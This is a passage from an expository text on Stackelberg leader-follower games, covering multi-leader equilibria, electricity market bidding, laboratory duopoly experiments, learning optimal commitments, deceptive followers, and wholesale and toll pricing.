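With two followers, private signals can help, because if the signal is always the same, each follower can predict what the other will do. In Conitzer and Korzhyk's example, the leader is a refuge manager and the followers are a lion and a photographer. The manager goes to one of two open places, A or B. The lion can go to A, B or a hiding place, and the photographer can go to A, go to B or go home.

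- The manager gets 2 for being where the lion is, 1 if the lion is in the open elsewhere, and 0 if it hides.
- The lion gets 1 unless it meets somebody, which gives it 0.
- The photographer gets 2 for finding the lion, 1 for staying home, and 0 for a wasted trip.

The manager's best plan is to toss a coin to choose A or B, send the lion to the other place, and tell the photographer to stay home. The photographer knows that the lion is equally likely to be at A or B, so a trip to either is worth 1 on average, no more than staying home. The lion meets nobody, and the manager gets 1.

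Without signals, the manager can get at most 1/2. The lion comes out only if it is certain to avoid the manager, so the manager has to commit to one place, say A. But if the lion went to B more than half the time, the photographer would go there too. At best, the lion visits B half the time and hides otherwise.

The plan depends on commitment, because the manager would rather join the lion once it has gone where it was told. It also depends on how ties are broken. The lion could hide and still get 1, and the photographer is indifferent about leaving home, so the program's answer holds only if both break their ties in the manager's favor. The program takes polynomial time in the size of the payoff table, but the table grows quickly with the number of players, and a game with ten players and three actions each has 59,049 outcomes.

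### When leaders compete

With several leaders, a solution is a Nash equilibrium among the leaders, each of whom anticipates how the followers will respond. *A Regularized Nikaido–Isoda Function Approach to Multi-Leader–Follower Games* (Hori, Okuno and Fukuda, 2026) describes two usual ways to compute this equilibrium. If the followers have a unique response to every set of commitments, one way is to substitute that response into each leader's objective, as in the market with two leaders. This leaves an ordinary simultaneous game among the leaders.

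The other way replaces the followers' problems with their KKT conditions. Each leader then solves a mathematical program with equilibrium constraints, an optimization problem whose constraints describe an equilibrium among the followers. Finding a Nash equilibrium between such leaders is called an equilibrium problem with equilibrium constraints, or EPEC. If a follower's problem isn't convex, a point can satisfy the KKT conditions without being optimal. Hori and colleagues propose replacing the conditions with a penalty on each leader that grows with how much the followers could still gain by changing their choices. This approximates the original game without using derivatives of the followers' cost functions.

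An EPEC may have no solution. *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* (2012) discusses a small example by Jong-Shi Pang and Masao Fukushima. Two leaders choose x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and the follower chooses y = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) to make up any shortfall from a total of 1. Leader 1 minimizes x₁/2 + y, and leader 2 minimizes −x₂/2 − y.

A unit of its own output costs leader 1 less than a unit of the follower's, so it fills the gap exactly, with x₁ = 1 − x₂. Leader 2 likes both its own output and the follower's, but each unit it adds displaces a unit of y until the gap closes. Its best choice is therefore at one end of the range, 0 if x₁ is below one half and 1 if x₁ is above. No pair of choices is stable, because if leader 2 picks 0, leader 1 picks 1, leader 2 switches to 1, leader 1 switches to 0, and leader 2 returns to 0.

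The follower's problem here is very simple, but the kink in its response makes leader 2's cost highest in the middle of the range, so leader 2's best response jumps from one end to the other. As in matching pennies, randomizing restores an equilibrium. If leader 2 chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, every x₁ gives leader 1 the same cost, and x₁ = 1/2 makes leader 2 indifferent between the two ends. The 2012 paper restores a pure-strategy equilibrium by requiring each leader's choice to be consistent with the other leader's forecast of the follower's response as well as its own. In its version of the example, this leaves leader 2 with only one permitted choice at the equilibrium, so the approach seems closer to changing the game than to solving it.

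Some games with several leaders do have an equilibrium. Kulkarni and Shanbhag (2014), in *An Existence Result for Hierarchical Stackelberg v/s Stackelberg Games*, consider leaders who all have the same stake in the followers' response. The rest of their objectives must fit a potential, a single function that changes by exactly as much as a leader's own objective when that leader alone changes its choice. The modeler can then add the shared part to the potential and optimize the sum, and any global optimum is an equilibrium. Their example is a network whose users each bear the full cost of congestion. Pang and Fukushima's leaders don't have the same stake, because one wants y low and the other wants it high.

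The market with two leaders has a potential once the modeler substitutes firm 3's response:

6(x + w) − (x² + w² + xw)/2.

It is highest at x = w = 4, the equilibrium found above.

Tie-breaking also gets harder with several leaders. Two leaders can each assume that a follower will break a tie in their favor, but they can't both be right if they want different things. Salas calls the matter delicate and still under discussion. The easiest way to avoid the problem is to model a follower whose best response is always unique.

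Leaders who can make binding agreements may avoid competing with each other. In Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2019), *Be a Leader or Become a Follower*, the leaders of a finite game agree on a joint plan with private signals, and any of them may opt out and become a follower. Two of the paper's three kinds of equilibrium always exist, but the strictest may not. The two leading firms would also gain from an agreement. If they agreed to produce 3 each, firm 3 would also produce 3 and each leader would earn 9 instead of 8. A firm that opted out would follow the remaining leader and earn 4.

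### Generators that bid into an electricity market

In many wholesale electricity markets, generators submit bids a day ahead, and a system operator decides how much each one produces. The generators are the leaders in the model, and each chooses its bid by anticipating how the operator will respond. The operator is the follower, even though it runs the market, because it acts after seeing the bids. It applies a published rule, which is to meet demand at the lowest total bid cost.

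Suppose demand is 100 units, two generators can each produce 60 at no cost, and no bid may exceed 10. The operator accepts the cheaper bid first and pays both generators the higher accepted bid. If generator 1 bids 5, generator 2 earns more by bidding 10 and selling the remaining 40 units, for 400, than by undercutting generator 1 and selling 60 units at 5, for 300. Generator 1 then sells 60 units at 10 and earns 600, so it has no reason to change its bid. In a second equilibrium the roles are reversed, and each generator prefers the equilibrium in which the other bids high.

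Brotcorne, Guillot and colleagues study a richer version in *Strategic Pricing in Electricity Markets with Pollution Constraints* (2026). Generators at different points of a network own several technologies and may bid anything from their true cost up to a cap. The operator minimizes the cost of the accepted bids plus any charge for pollution, subject to local demand, energy losses in the lines, production limits and a cap on emissions. Each generator receives a local price that reflects the cost of delivering one more unit there. The line losses guarantee that the operator's power flows are unique, and its production plan and prices are also unique under further conditions. Where the production plan isn't unique, the model uses the average of the corner solutions.

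The team replaced the operator's problem with its KKT conditions and ran a solver from a grid of starting bids. Since the generators' problems aren't convex, a solver's answer is only a candidate. For each candidate they solved every generator's bidding problem again with the other bids fixed, and kept the candidate only if nobody could gain more than a small tolerance. (A solver that stops at a local optimum could still miss a profitable bid.) They ran this on four test networks, the largest a three-region network based on Chile's:

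| Network and policy | Starting points | Starts that gave a candidate | Starts needed for an equilibrium | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two locations, one technology each, pollution charge | 9 | 100% | 1.05 | 1.5 s |
| Two locations, two technologies each, pollution charge | 81 | 100% | 1.05 | 2.1 s |
| The same, emissions cap | 81 | 99% | 1.67 | 2.2 s |
| The same with unequal generators, emissions cap | 81 | 99.6% | 1.45 | 1.7 s |
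| Three regions, pollution charge | 512 | 32% | 78 | 261 s |

The last three columns are averages over successful searches only, so they understate the difficulty.

In the symmetric network with two technologies, the generators kept using the dirtier one until the charge on it reached about 0.25, then switched all at once, while prices changed smoothly. A cap changed the mix gradually, but prices jumped as soon as the cap took effect. With unequal generators, the same cap allowed a range of equilibrium prices. The search normally stopped at the first equilibrium it found, so the price from a single run can be misleading.

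For some values of the cap, the search found no equilibrium. Brotcorne and colleagues tried a finer grid, which didn't help, and left those points blank in their plots. They concluded that an equilibrium may not exist there or may be extremely hard to find. On the Chilean network they couldn't compute equilibria reliably with a binding cap, so they studied only the pollution charge, and even then had gaps near the charge at which gas replaces coal. Leaving the gaps visible was the right decision. A failed search doesn't prove that there is no equilibrium, but a line drawn through the gap would be a forecast with nothing behind it, and these gaps lie close to the switch that a regulator would most want to understand. (They did keep connecting lines in the Chilean plots of pollution and energy mix, with a warning not to read them as equilibrium values.)

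A simpler model is sometimes enough. In *Bidding strategies for energy storage operators in a 100% renewable electricity market*, Abate, Keles and colleagues (2025) modeled companies in western Denmark that store electricity and sell it later. A stepped demand curve replaces the operator's decision, and the companies choose quantities at the same time, each accounting for its own effect on the price. They looked for equilibria by having the companies best-respond in turn, which suits this model because all the companies are on the same level. Storage reduced shortages and waste, but when a few companies owned most of it, they had an incentive to withhold some of it to raise prices.

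## Handling a follower whose response is unknown or imperfect

In the models so far, the leader knows the follower's payoffs and the follower maximizes them. Laboratory experiments are a good test of the second assumption because the experimenter sets the payoffs, so any gap between predicted and actual behavior must come from the players.

### What people do when someone else goes first

Huck, Müller and Normann (2001), in *Stackelberg beats Cournot*, had people play a quantity duopoly in which each unit cost 6 and the price was 30 minus total output. This is the duopoly of the first section with every quantity doubled. The leader should produce 12 and the follower 6, earning 72 and 36. Firms that choose at the same time should each produce 8 and earn 64. In one set of sessions, 22 leaders and 22 followers played ten rounds with changing partners, choosing whole-number quantities from 3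 to 15.

The leaders produced 10.19 on average and the followers 8.32. At those outputs a leader earns about 56, less than if nobody had led.

Lau and Leung (2006), in *Non-Stackelberg outcomes in Stackelberg duopoly experiments*, reexamined individual choices. Followers gave the profit-maximizing response in only 50.9% of the 220 cases, and on average they produced more than that response. Leaders chose the textbook output of 12 in 27.3% of all cases but only 13.6% in the ninth round, so they moved away from it with experience.

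Followers can punish a greedy leader at little cost to themselves because a follower's profit curve is nearly flat around its peak. If the leader produces 12 and the follower produces 8 instead of its best response of 6, the follower's profit falls from 36 to 32 and the leader's from 72 to 48.

Lau and Leung explain the behavior by supposing that some followers dislike earning less than the leader. Such a follower subtracts from its own profit a times the amount by which the leader is ahead. It responds normally to outputs up to 8. Above 8 it matches the leader's output, which makes their profits equal, until matching costs too much. Lau and Leung estimate that about 39% of followers are like this, with a at about 5.2, so that they match up to an output of about 11. With those numbers, the leader's prospects are:

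| Leader's output | Profit-maximizing follower | Inequality-averse follower | Leader's profit if all followers maximize profit | Leader's average profit with the estimated mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| 9 | 7.5 | 9 | 67.5 | 62.3 |
| 10 | 7 | 10 | 70 | 58.4 |
| 12 | 6 | 11.0 | 72 | 48.7 |

The leader's best plan against this mix is to produce 8 and make no use of the first move. If half the followers are averse to inequality, a weaker aversion, with a equal to one third, is enough to make this plan best.

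The surviving records don't show which player made which choice, so Lau and Leung had to treat the 220 choices as independent, which weakens the estimate. A follower that doesn't mind inequality at all may also punish, if it expects leaders to learn from the punishment.

Müller and Tan (2011), in *Who acts more like a game theorist?*, found followers of both kinds. They ran the same market for 15 rounds, and individual leaders and followers produced average outputs of 10.37 and 7.77. In some sessions, they asked followers how they would respond to every possible leader output. The average response fell until the leader's output reached 7, rose until 11 or 12, and then fell again, much as Lau and Leung's model predicts. But some followers who had punished high outputs throughout went back to maximizing profit in the last round, while others punished to the end. Müller and Tan rematched partners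 at random, but the individuals played in groups of only three leaders and three followers, so a follower who punished a leader could well meet that leader again.

Experiments give mixed results on whether teams, used as stand-ins for firms, are more calculating than individuals. Müller and Tan found that three-person teams were not. Over 15 rounds, their leaders averaged an output of 8.41, barely above the simultaneous output. Hildenbrand (2013), in *Is a "Firm" a Firm?*, organized teams differently and found them closer to profit maximization than individuals. Nese, O'Higgins and Sbriglia (2023) found that information also matters. In their sequential pricing game, prices came very close to the equilibrium when players could see the prices in all markets, and fuller information made players retaliate less.

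The follower's payoffs should describe what it wants, and profit is only one guess at that. Suppose the follower in the two-by-two game loses 0.2 for each unit by which the leader is ahead. Right is then worth 0.8 − 1.4p to the follower, where p is the probability of Up, and Left is still worth p. The follower switches to Left at p = 1/3 instead of 1/2, and the leader's best payoff drops from 2.5 to 2.33. If the follower loses more than 1 per unit, it plays Left even if the leader commits to Down, and the leader's best payoff is 1. These games can be solved in the same way as before. A follower that punishes the leader to change its future behavior is harder to model, because no payoff table for a single round describes it.

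### Followers who make mistakes

Other followers want what the model assumes but don't always choose it. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's quantal response model of 1995 lets the follower choose better actions more often, without always choosing the best. In its usual form, which *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) also uses, the probability of action b is

exp(λf(b)) / Σ exp(λf(b′)),

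where f(b) is the follower's expected payoff from b, given the leader's commitment, and the sum runs over all its actions. The number λ measures precision. At λ = 0 the follower picks at random, and as λ grows it approaches a best response. A quantal Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best commitment against such a follower.

In the two-by-two game, the probability of Right is

R = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(1 − 2p))),

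and the leader's average payoff is p + 2R.

| λ | Best probability of Up | Follower plays Right | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 27% | 1.54 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 85% | 1.77 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 95% | 2.11 |
| 20 | 0.39 | 99% | 2.37 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 99.7% | 2.47 |

The equal mixture, which is best against a perfect follower who breaks ties in the leader's favor, earns only 1.5 at every λ, because the follower is indifferent and chooses each action half the time. Oddly, the top of the table shows that the leader earns more against a follower who picks at random than against a slightly attentive one, because the leader can always play Up without causing the follower to choose Left.

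As λ grows, the leader's payoff approaches 2.5. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) proves that the payoff approaches the strong Stackelberg value in any finite game where the leader can get arbitrarily close to that value with commitments that give the follower a single best response. The same condition let the leader adjust its commitment slightly to avoid a tie between the follower's best responses.

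The model also removes the sudden drop at the tie. *Responding to Promises* (2024) shows that the leader's payoff varies smoothly with its commitment when the follower responds this way. The payoff can still have more than one peak. At λ = 1.05, the two-by-two game has one peak at p = 0.29 and a slightly higher one at p = 1, so a solver that only moves uphill may stop at the lower peak.

The modeler can estimate λ from how often the follower chooses each action, because the logarithm of the odds of Right against Left equals λ times the difference in payoffs. If the follower plays Right 88% of the time when p = 0.4, the log odds are about 2, the payoff difference is 0.2, and λ is about 10. When the payoffs are also unknown, the modeler can estimate only the product of λ and the payoff difference, so doubling every payoff and halving λ fits the data equally well. Still, a follower's occasional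 mistakes show how strongly it prefers one action to another, while error-free play shows only which action it prefers. *Actions Speak What You Want* (2023) uses this to learn a follower's payoffs from its choices alone in games that move between states.

Quantal response would be the wrong model for the laboratory duopoly. Producing one unit too few reduces a follower's profit as much as producing one too many, so a merely careless follower would err in both directions, but the followers in the experiments mostly erred by producing too much. Where the modeler has no data on how often the follower errs, a safety margin of the kind Gan and colleagues proposed needs fewer assumptions than quantal response.

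### Mapping the follower's responses by trial

A leader who meets the same follower repeatedly can try different commitments and watch what happens. Trying them costs something, and the usual measure of the cost is regret. Over T rounds, regret is

T × (the payoff from the best commitment) − (the leader's total expected payoff).

In the two-by-two game, a leader who always plays Down earns 2 a round instead of 2.5, so its regret after T rounds is T/2. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per round goes to zero. If regret equals the square root of T, the average loss is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000.

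Suppose the follower switches from Right to Left at p = 0.2, but the leader doesn't know this. The leader can find the switching point by trial, without learning the follower's payoffs. It tries Down (p = 0) and sees Right, then tries Up (p = 1) and sees Left, so the switch lies somewhere between. It then tries p = 0.5 and sees Left, 0.25 and sees Left, and 0.125 and sees Right. Each of these trials halves the interval, so after ten of them the leader knows the switching point to within a thousandth. It then commits to a p just below that point, where the follower still plays Right, and earns almost 2.2.

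When the leader has more than two actions, the follower's response changes at a boundary instead of a single point. The follower's expected payoff from each action is linear in the leader's probabilities, so the commitments that make one action better than another lie on one side of a line, a plane or its equivalent in more dimensions. In the earlier game with Up, Middle and Down, the commitments form a triangle, and the follower plays Left, Centre or Right according to which of the leader's actions is most likely. Searching along the edge from Up to Middle finds the point where the follower switches from Left to Centre, which is at equal probabilities. One more search inside the triangle finds a second point on that boundary, which is enough to determine the line. Once the leader has all the boundaries, it can solve one linear program per region, as it would if it knew the follower's payoffs.

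Letchford and colleagues gave the first algorithm that learns the optimal commitment from sampled responses. Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*, found it highly inefficient in some cases. One difficulty with random sampling is that the follower may play the action the leader wants against only a small share of commitments. If that share is one in a million, the leader needs about a million random tries to see the action once. For security games with n targets and payoffs of L bits, Peng and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed from order n^6.5 × L to order n³ × L. But they proved that in general games the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of leader actions.

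### When a different type turns up each round

The search above works only if the follower stays the same. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, study a game in which the follower's type is drawn at random each round and the leader knows neither the types' payoffs nor their probabilities. Earlier work had assumed that the leader knew the payoffs of every possible type, which in a security game means knowing what every possible attacker wants.

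What the leader can learn depends on whether it sees the follower's type after each round or only its action. For example, suppose the leader earns 1 if the follower plays Right and 0 if it plays Left, and two follower types are equally likely. Type A plays Right when p is at least 0.3720, and type B plays Right when p is at most 0.3721. When p is between those numbers, both types play Right and the leader earns 1. For any other p, only one type plays Right, and the leader earns 0.5 on average.

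A leader who sees only actions observes the same even split of Left and Right at p = 0.1, 0.37 and 0.9. It can't tell whether to raise or lower p, so it has to test about 10,000 narrow intervals one by one, taking about two rounds for each. If the leader also sees types, it can run a separate binary search for each type's switching point and finish in a few dozen rounds.

Bollini and colleagues prove the general version by constructing about 2^(2L) games, where L is the number of bits in the follower's payoffs. Each game has its own small region in which every type plays the one action that benefits the leader, and the leader sees identical behavior everywhere outside it. For any algorithm that receives only actions as feedback, at least one of these games produces regret of order 2^(2L) over about 2^(2L) rounds, even with a fixed small number of actions and types. With 32-bit payoffs, 2^(2L)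 is 2^64, or about 18 billion billion. They describe this as showing that no-regret learning is unattainable. The theorem covers only a period of that length, not what happens after it, but no leader will play that many rounds.

When the leader also sees types, their algorithm has regret of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. It works in stages, each with a tolerance ε:

- It plays about 1/ε² rounds to estimate how common each type is, and sets aside types rarer than ε, which would take too long to study.
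- It maps the response regions of the remaining types.
- It discards every commitment that is worse than the best by more than about ε, then halves ε and starts again.

The square root comes from adding up the losses. A stage lasts about 1/ε² rounds and loses about ε in each, or 1/ε in total. Since ε halves from one stage to the next, each stage loses about twice as much as the one before, and the last accounts for about half of the total loss. If the last stage takes up most of the T rounds, 1/ε² is about T and the total loss is about √T. The constants still grow quickly with the number of leader actions, which is unavoidable by Peng and colleagues' result.

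### Learning by gradients

When choices are continuous, a player can learn by moving its choice slightly in the direction that raises its payoff. Suppose the leader chooses x to maximize F(x, y) and the follower chooses y to maximize f(x, y). If each player treats the other's choice as fixed, the leader changes x in proportion to ∂F/∂x and the follower changes y in proportion to ∂f/∂y. These simultaneous updates stop only where both derivatives are zero, which is the first-order condition for a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

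A leader who anticipates the follower's response r(x) has to climb F(x, r(x)) instead. By the chain rule, its slope is

∂F/∂x + (∂F/∂y) × r′(x).

The second term is what simultaneous updates leave out. To find r′(x), note that at a best response the follower can't gain from a small change, so ∂f/∂y = 0 at y = r(x) for every x. Differentiating this equation with respect to x gives

∂²f/∂x∂y + (∂²f/∂y²) × r′(x) = 0,

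and so r′(x) = −(∂²f/∂x∂y) / (∂²f/∂y²), provided the follower's payoff curves downward at that point.

In the duopoly, F is (12 − x − y)x and f is (12 − x − y)y. The second derivatives of f are −1 and −2, so r′(x) is −1/2, which matches the response y = 6 − x/2. The leader's two possible updates are:

| | Formula | At outputs (4, 4) | At outputs (6, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 12 − 2x − y | 0 | −3 |
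| Stackelberg | 12 − 2x − y + x/2 | 2 | 0 |

Firms that learn simultaneously settle at (4, 4), and if they start at (6, 3), the leader cuts its output. With the extra term, the leader raises its output from (4, 4) and the firms settle at (6, 3).

The leader needs to know or estimate the follower's second derivatives, and errors in them affect the result. If firm 1 believes the response slope is −0.3, its output settles at 5 and it earns 17.5 instead of 18. The formula also assumes that the follower is at its best response, which is only roughly true while both are still learning. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2020) analyzed this kind of learning and gave convergence guarantees. According to *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (Jeong and Lee, 2026), such guarantees are local, so they apply to players who start close enough to the solution.

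### Learning that goes round in circles

Jeong and Lee study stochastic games, in which the players move between states. A Q-value is a player's estimate of its total future payoff, discounted by a factor γ per step, if the players take given actions now. In each iteration, the follower picks the action with its highest Q-value for each action the leader could take, the leader picks its best action given those responses, and both recompute their Q-values from the result.

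Their main theorem says that after k steps the error in the Q-values is at most

6γ^k/(1 − γ) + 3ε/(1 − γ).

The first part of the guaranteed error shrinks to zero, but the second part depends on ε and does not. ε can be large because it has to cover how much a player's value could drop if the other player acted differently. In the paper's test, a game with one state and γ = 0.8, the assumption requires ε to be at least 0.5 even when the Q-values are exactly right. The guaranteed error therefore never falls below 7.5, although no correct Q-value in the game is above 4.1. The iteration did far better than this guarantee, and its errors fell geometrically.

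Jeong and Lee also remark that without suitable conditions the iteration can end in a cycle instead of an equilibrium. They give no example, but a game of a kind that Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman studied in 2005 provides one. The leader decides in state A and the follower in state B, and each can keep the game in its state or send it to the other. Let γ be 0.75, and let the payoffs be:

| | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
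|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps at A | 1 | 0 |
| Leader sends from A | 0 | 3 |
| Follower keeps at B | 3 | 1 |
| Follower sends from B | 0 | 0 |

If both keep, the leader gets a total of 4 from A but could get 9 by sending the game to B, where the follower would keep it. So the leader starts sending. The follower then prefers to send too, for 4.5 instead of 4, because the game will soon come back with another 3. Once both send, the leader gets nothing and does better to keep. The follower then has no reason to send and goes back to keeping. For every pair of fixed actions, at least one player has a reason to switch, so the iteration never converges.

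Yet the leader does have a best commitment in this game, which is to keep at A. The follower would then keep at B, and the leader would get 4 from A and 12 from B. If the leader committed to sending instead, the follower would send too and the leader would get nothing. The iteration doesn't find the best commitment because the leader reconsiders at every step, taking the follower's latest choice at B as given. Jeong and Lee use "Stackelberg equilibrium" both for the leader's best commitment and for a point where the iteration settles, and this game has only the first. A modeler who sees such a cycle should check whether the algorithm ever commits the leader to a choice.

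### Followers who feign other preferences

A follower who knows that the leader is learning from its responses has a reason to distort them. In the two-by-two game, the leader's best mixed commitment gives the leader 2.5 and the follower 0.5. If the follower acts as though Down-Right were worth 0.01 to it instead of 1, it plays Left whenever the probability of Up is above about 1%. The leader learns this response and commits to Up just under 1% of the time. The leader's payoff falls to 2.01, and the follower's true payoff rises to 0.99.

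In the duopoly, firm 2 could produce 6 whatever firm 1 does. A leader who learned that response would maximize (6 − x)x and produce 3, so firm 2 would earn 18 and firm 1 only 9, and firm 2 would in effect be the leader. Müller and Tan's followers who punished until the last round did something similar. The threat to produce 6 was empty when firm 1 knew firm 2's costs and the game was played once, but it works on a leader whose only evidence is firm 2's behavior.

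*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues) studied how far such deception can go. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) states that the follower can induce any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin value, the most it can guarantee against a hostile follower. The follower does this by acting as hostile as possible unless the leader makes the desired commitment. In the two-by-two game the leader's maximin value is 1, though the follower has no reason to push the leader down that far. In many security games the follower, who is the attacker, does have a reason to, because its best lie is to pretend to have payoffs that make the game zero-sum.

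These results assumed that the follower knew the leader's payoffs, which seemed to offer leaders some protection. Chen and colleagues showed that the follower can learn what it needs by reporting invented payoffs, watching which commitment the leader makes, and trying again under a new identity, as a customer with several accounts could. For example, by feigning payoffs that make Right always better than Left, the follower learns which of the leader's actions is best against Right. Slightly altered reports then let it compare the leader's payoffs from other outcomes. The number of reports and the computing time grow only polynomially. The leader is unlikely to notice, because each false customer behaves exactly as its reported payoffs imply. But the result requires a leader who commits optimally against every report and never suspects that the reports are connected.

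A leader who expects deception can announce in advance how it will respond to each possible report, choosing the rule so that the follower gains little by lying. Chen and colleagues note that finding the best such rule is NP-hard, even approximately. They also describe work by Haghtalab and colleagues (2022) on a leader who is more patient than the follower. Such a leader can discourage lying by reacting slowly, because a lie lowers the follower's payoff now and raises it only later. Suppose one false answer lowers the follower's payoff by 0.2 today and raises it by 0.49 in every round once the leader acts on it, and the follower values each round at 0.9 times the one before. If the leader acts on the lie from the next round, the later gain is worth about 4.4 to the follower today. If the leader waits another 30 rounds, the gain is worth less than 0.2, so the follower does better to answer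 honestly.

This fails against a follower as patient as the leader, and a customer with many accounts may be that patient. The leader then needs evidence that the follower can't fake as easily. For example, it could limit each verified person to one account or, in the duopoly, estimate firm 2's costs from its published financial statements.

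## Setting prices and tolls when buyers and drivers respond

A seller who posts a price and lets buyers decide how much to take is a leader, and the price is its commitment. The seller wants a higher price and buyers want a lower one, but both lose when the price prevents a sale that would have benefited them.

### A manufacturer and a retailer

Suppose a manufacturer sells to one retailer, who resells to the public. The manufacturer leads by committing to a wholesale price w, and the retailer follows by choosing a retail price p. The public then buys 12 − p units. The retailer's only cost is the wholesale price, and the manufacturer has no costs.

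The retailer earns (p − w)(12 − p), which is highest at p = 6 + w/2. It then sells 6 − w/2 units, so the manufacturer maximizes

w(6 − w/2) = 6w − w²/2.

The best wholesale price is 6. The retailer then charges 9 and sells 3 units, so the manufacturer earns 18 and the retailer earns 9. Ties don't arise, because the retailer has a single best price for every w below 12. The manufacturer's commitment to this price needs a contract, because once the retailer has taken orders for 3 units at 9, the manufacturer would gain by raising the wholesale price to just under 9.

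The profits match those of the quantity duopoly because the algebra is the same. If the retailer adds a margin of m, the retail price is w + m, so the manufacturer earns w(12 − w − m) and the retailer earns m(12 − w − m). Because margins replace outputs, the effect on the public is reversed. In the duopoly, the leader's larger output lowered the price from 4 to 3. Here, if the firms set their margins at the same time, each would choose 4 and the retail price would be 8. When the manufacturer moves first, the price rises to 9.

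A merged firm would charge 6, sell 6 units and earn 36, while the separate firms earn 27 between them. Economists call this double marginalization, because each firm adds its own margin without counting the sales the other loses as a result. If the retailer cut its price from 9 to 8, it would sell a fourth unit. The manufacturer's profit would rise from 18 to 24, but the retailer's would fall from 9 to 8, so the retailer keeps the price at 9.

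A fixed fee recovers the loss. If the manufacturer sets the wholesale price at zero and charges a fee for the right to sell the product, the retailer charges 6 and earns 36 before paying the fee. The fee doesn't affect the retail price, because it is the same however much the retailer sells. The manufacturer can ask for almost 36, but at exactly 36 the retailer has no reason to accept. Any fee between 18 and 27 leaves both firms better off than they would be with a wholesale price of 6 and no fee.

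A single fee works less well when retailers differ in size. A high fee turns the small ones away, and a low fee gives up money the large ones would have paid. A toll road operator has the same problem with drivers.

### One toll road

Suppose 100 drivers can use either a toll road or a slower free road. Sixty of them value the time saved on the toll road at 4, and the other 40 value it at 7. The operator leads by posting a toll, and each driver pays it if the time saved is worth more to them than the toll. For now, traffic doesn't slow anybody down, so the drivers don't affect each other.

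| Toll | Revenue if indifferent drivers pay | Revenue if indifferent drivers stay away |
|---|---|---|
| 3.99 | 399 | 399 |
| 4 | 400 | 160 |
| 7 | 280 | 0 |

In the strong version, the operator needs to consider only tolls of 4 and 7, because at any other toll it could charge a little more without losing a driver. A toll of 4 brings in more revenue than a toll of 7 unless at least 58 of the 100 drivers gain 7. In the weak version there is no optimal toll, so in practice the operator would charge just below 4.

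The operator should set the toll further below its estimate of the drivers' gain when it is less sure of that estimate. If the 60 drivers actually gain 3.80, they will avoid a toll of 3.99, which then raises about 160. A toll of 3.50 would have raised 350.

### Tolls on a network

Labbé, Marcotte and Savard studied the general problem in *A Bilevel Model of Taxation and Its Application to Optimal Highway Pricing* (1998). The leader sets tolls on some roads in a network, and drivers take the route with the lowest total of tolls and other costs, such as time and fuel.

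Roch, Marcotte and Savard (2005), in *An approximation algorithm for Stackelberg network pricing*, give an example in which the cheapest route uses two toll roads. Avoiding the first costs a driver an extra 11, avoiding the second costs 7, and a free road that avoids both costs 4. The tolls must therefore satisfy

T₁ ≤ 11, T₂ ≤ 7 and T₁ + T₂ ≤ 4.

The leader can earn at most 4, for example by setting both tolls at 2, or slightly less to avoid a tie with the free road.

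Sometimes the leader earns more by paying drivers to use a road. Suppose a route uses toll roads A, B and C in turn. One toll-free detour avoids A and B at a cost of 3, another avoids B and C at a cost of 3, and avoiding all three costs 10. If no toll can be negative, the leader does best by charging 3 on A, nothing on B and 3 on C, for a total of 6. If it pays drivers 1 to use B, both detours become less attractive, so it can charge 4 on A and 4 on C and earn 7 after the payment. Labbé, Marcotte and Savard constructed networks in which the optimal tolls include such a subsidy.

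Once the leader knows which route it wants drivers to take, finding the tolls is a linear program. Choosing the route is harder, because a network can have exponentially many. Roch and colleagues proved that the problem is strongly NP-hard even when all drivers have the same origin and destination. They encode a logic puzzle as a network in which each route stands for a set of true-or-false choices. Contradictory choices open a free shortcut that limits the tolls, so the leader can earn the maximum only if the puzzle has a solution. Their fast approximation method guarantees at least the optimal revenue divided by (½ log₂ m + 1), where m is the number of toll roads, which is a third of the optimum when there are 16 toll roads.

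Real drivers also slow each other down. Modelers usually assume that drivers settle into a Wardrop equilibrium, in which no driver can reduce their own total of time and tolls by changing route. If the travel time on each road depends only on that road's traffic, the equilibrium solves a single convex optimization problem, so the modeler can treat thousands of drivers as one follower.

Anjos and Neto (2026), in *Single-level reformulations for network pricing under Wardrop equilibrium with separable affine costs*, used duality to replace that follower. They tested the method on 55 revenue problems from a 12-junction part of the Sioux Falls network, a standard benchmark, with 30 minutes for each. It solved 52, while an earlier method solved 33. The cap on tolls mattered a great deal:

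| Cap on each toll | Solved by the new method | Solved by the earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Half the usual cap | 55 | 41 |
| Usual cap | 52 | 33 |
| No cap | 23 | 8 |

A problem's size was a poor guide to its difficulty. The solver took 28 seconds to solve one with 132 origin-destination pairs, but it examined more than 3.7 million branches without solving another that had the same number of toll roads and only 8 pairs.

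### A toll for revenue and a toll against congestion

Roch and colleagues call the revenue problem "almost zero-sum", since whatever drivers pay in tolls goes to the leader. An authority that wants to reduce congestion has goals closer to those of drivers, and may choose a very different toll.

Suppose 100 drivers choose between two roads. The toll road takes x/10 units of time when x drivers use it, the free road takes 4 + y/10 when y drivers use it, and a unit of time is worth 1 in money. In equilibrium both roads cost a driver the same, so a toll of t leaves 70 − 5t drivers on the toll road.

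| Toll | Drivers on the toll road | Time on the toll road | Time on the free road | Total time | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 7 | 7 | 700 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 6 | 8 | 680 | 120 |
| 7 | 35 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 805 | 245 |

A toll of 2 minimizes total time, while a toll of 7 maximizes revenue. The higher toll makes congestion worse than having no toll, because it crowds drivers onto the free road.

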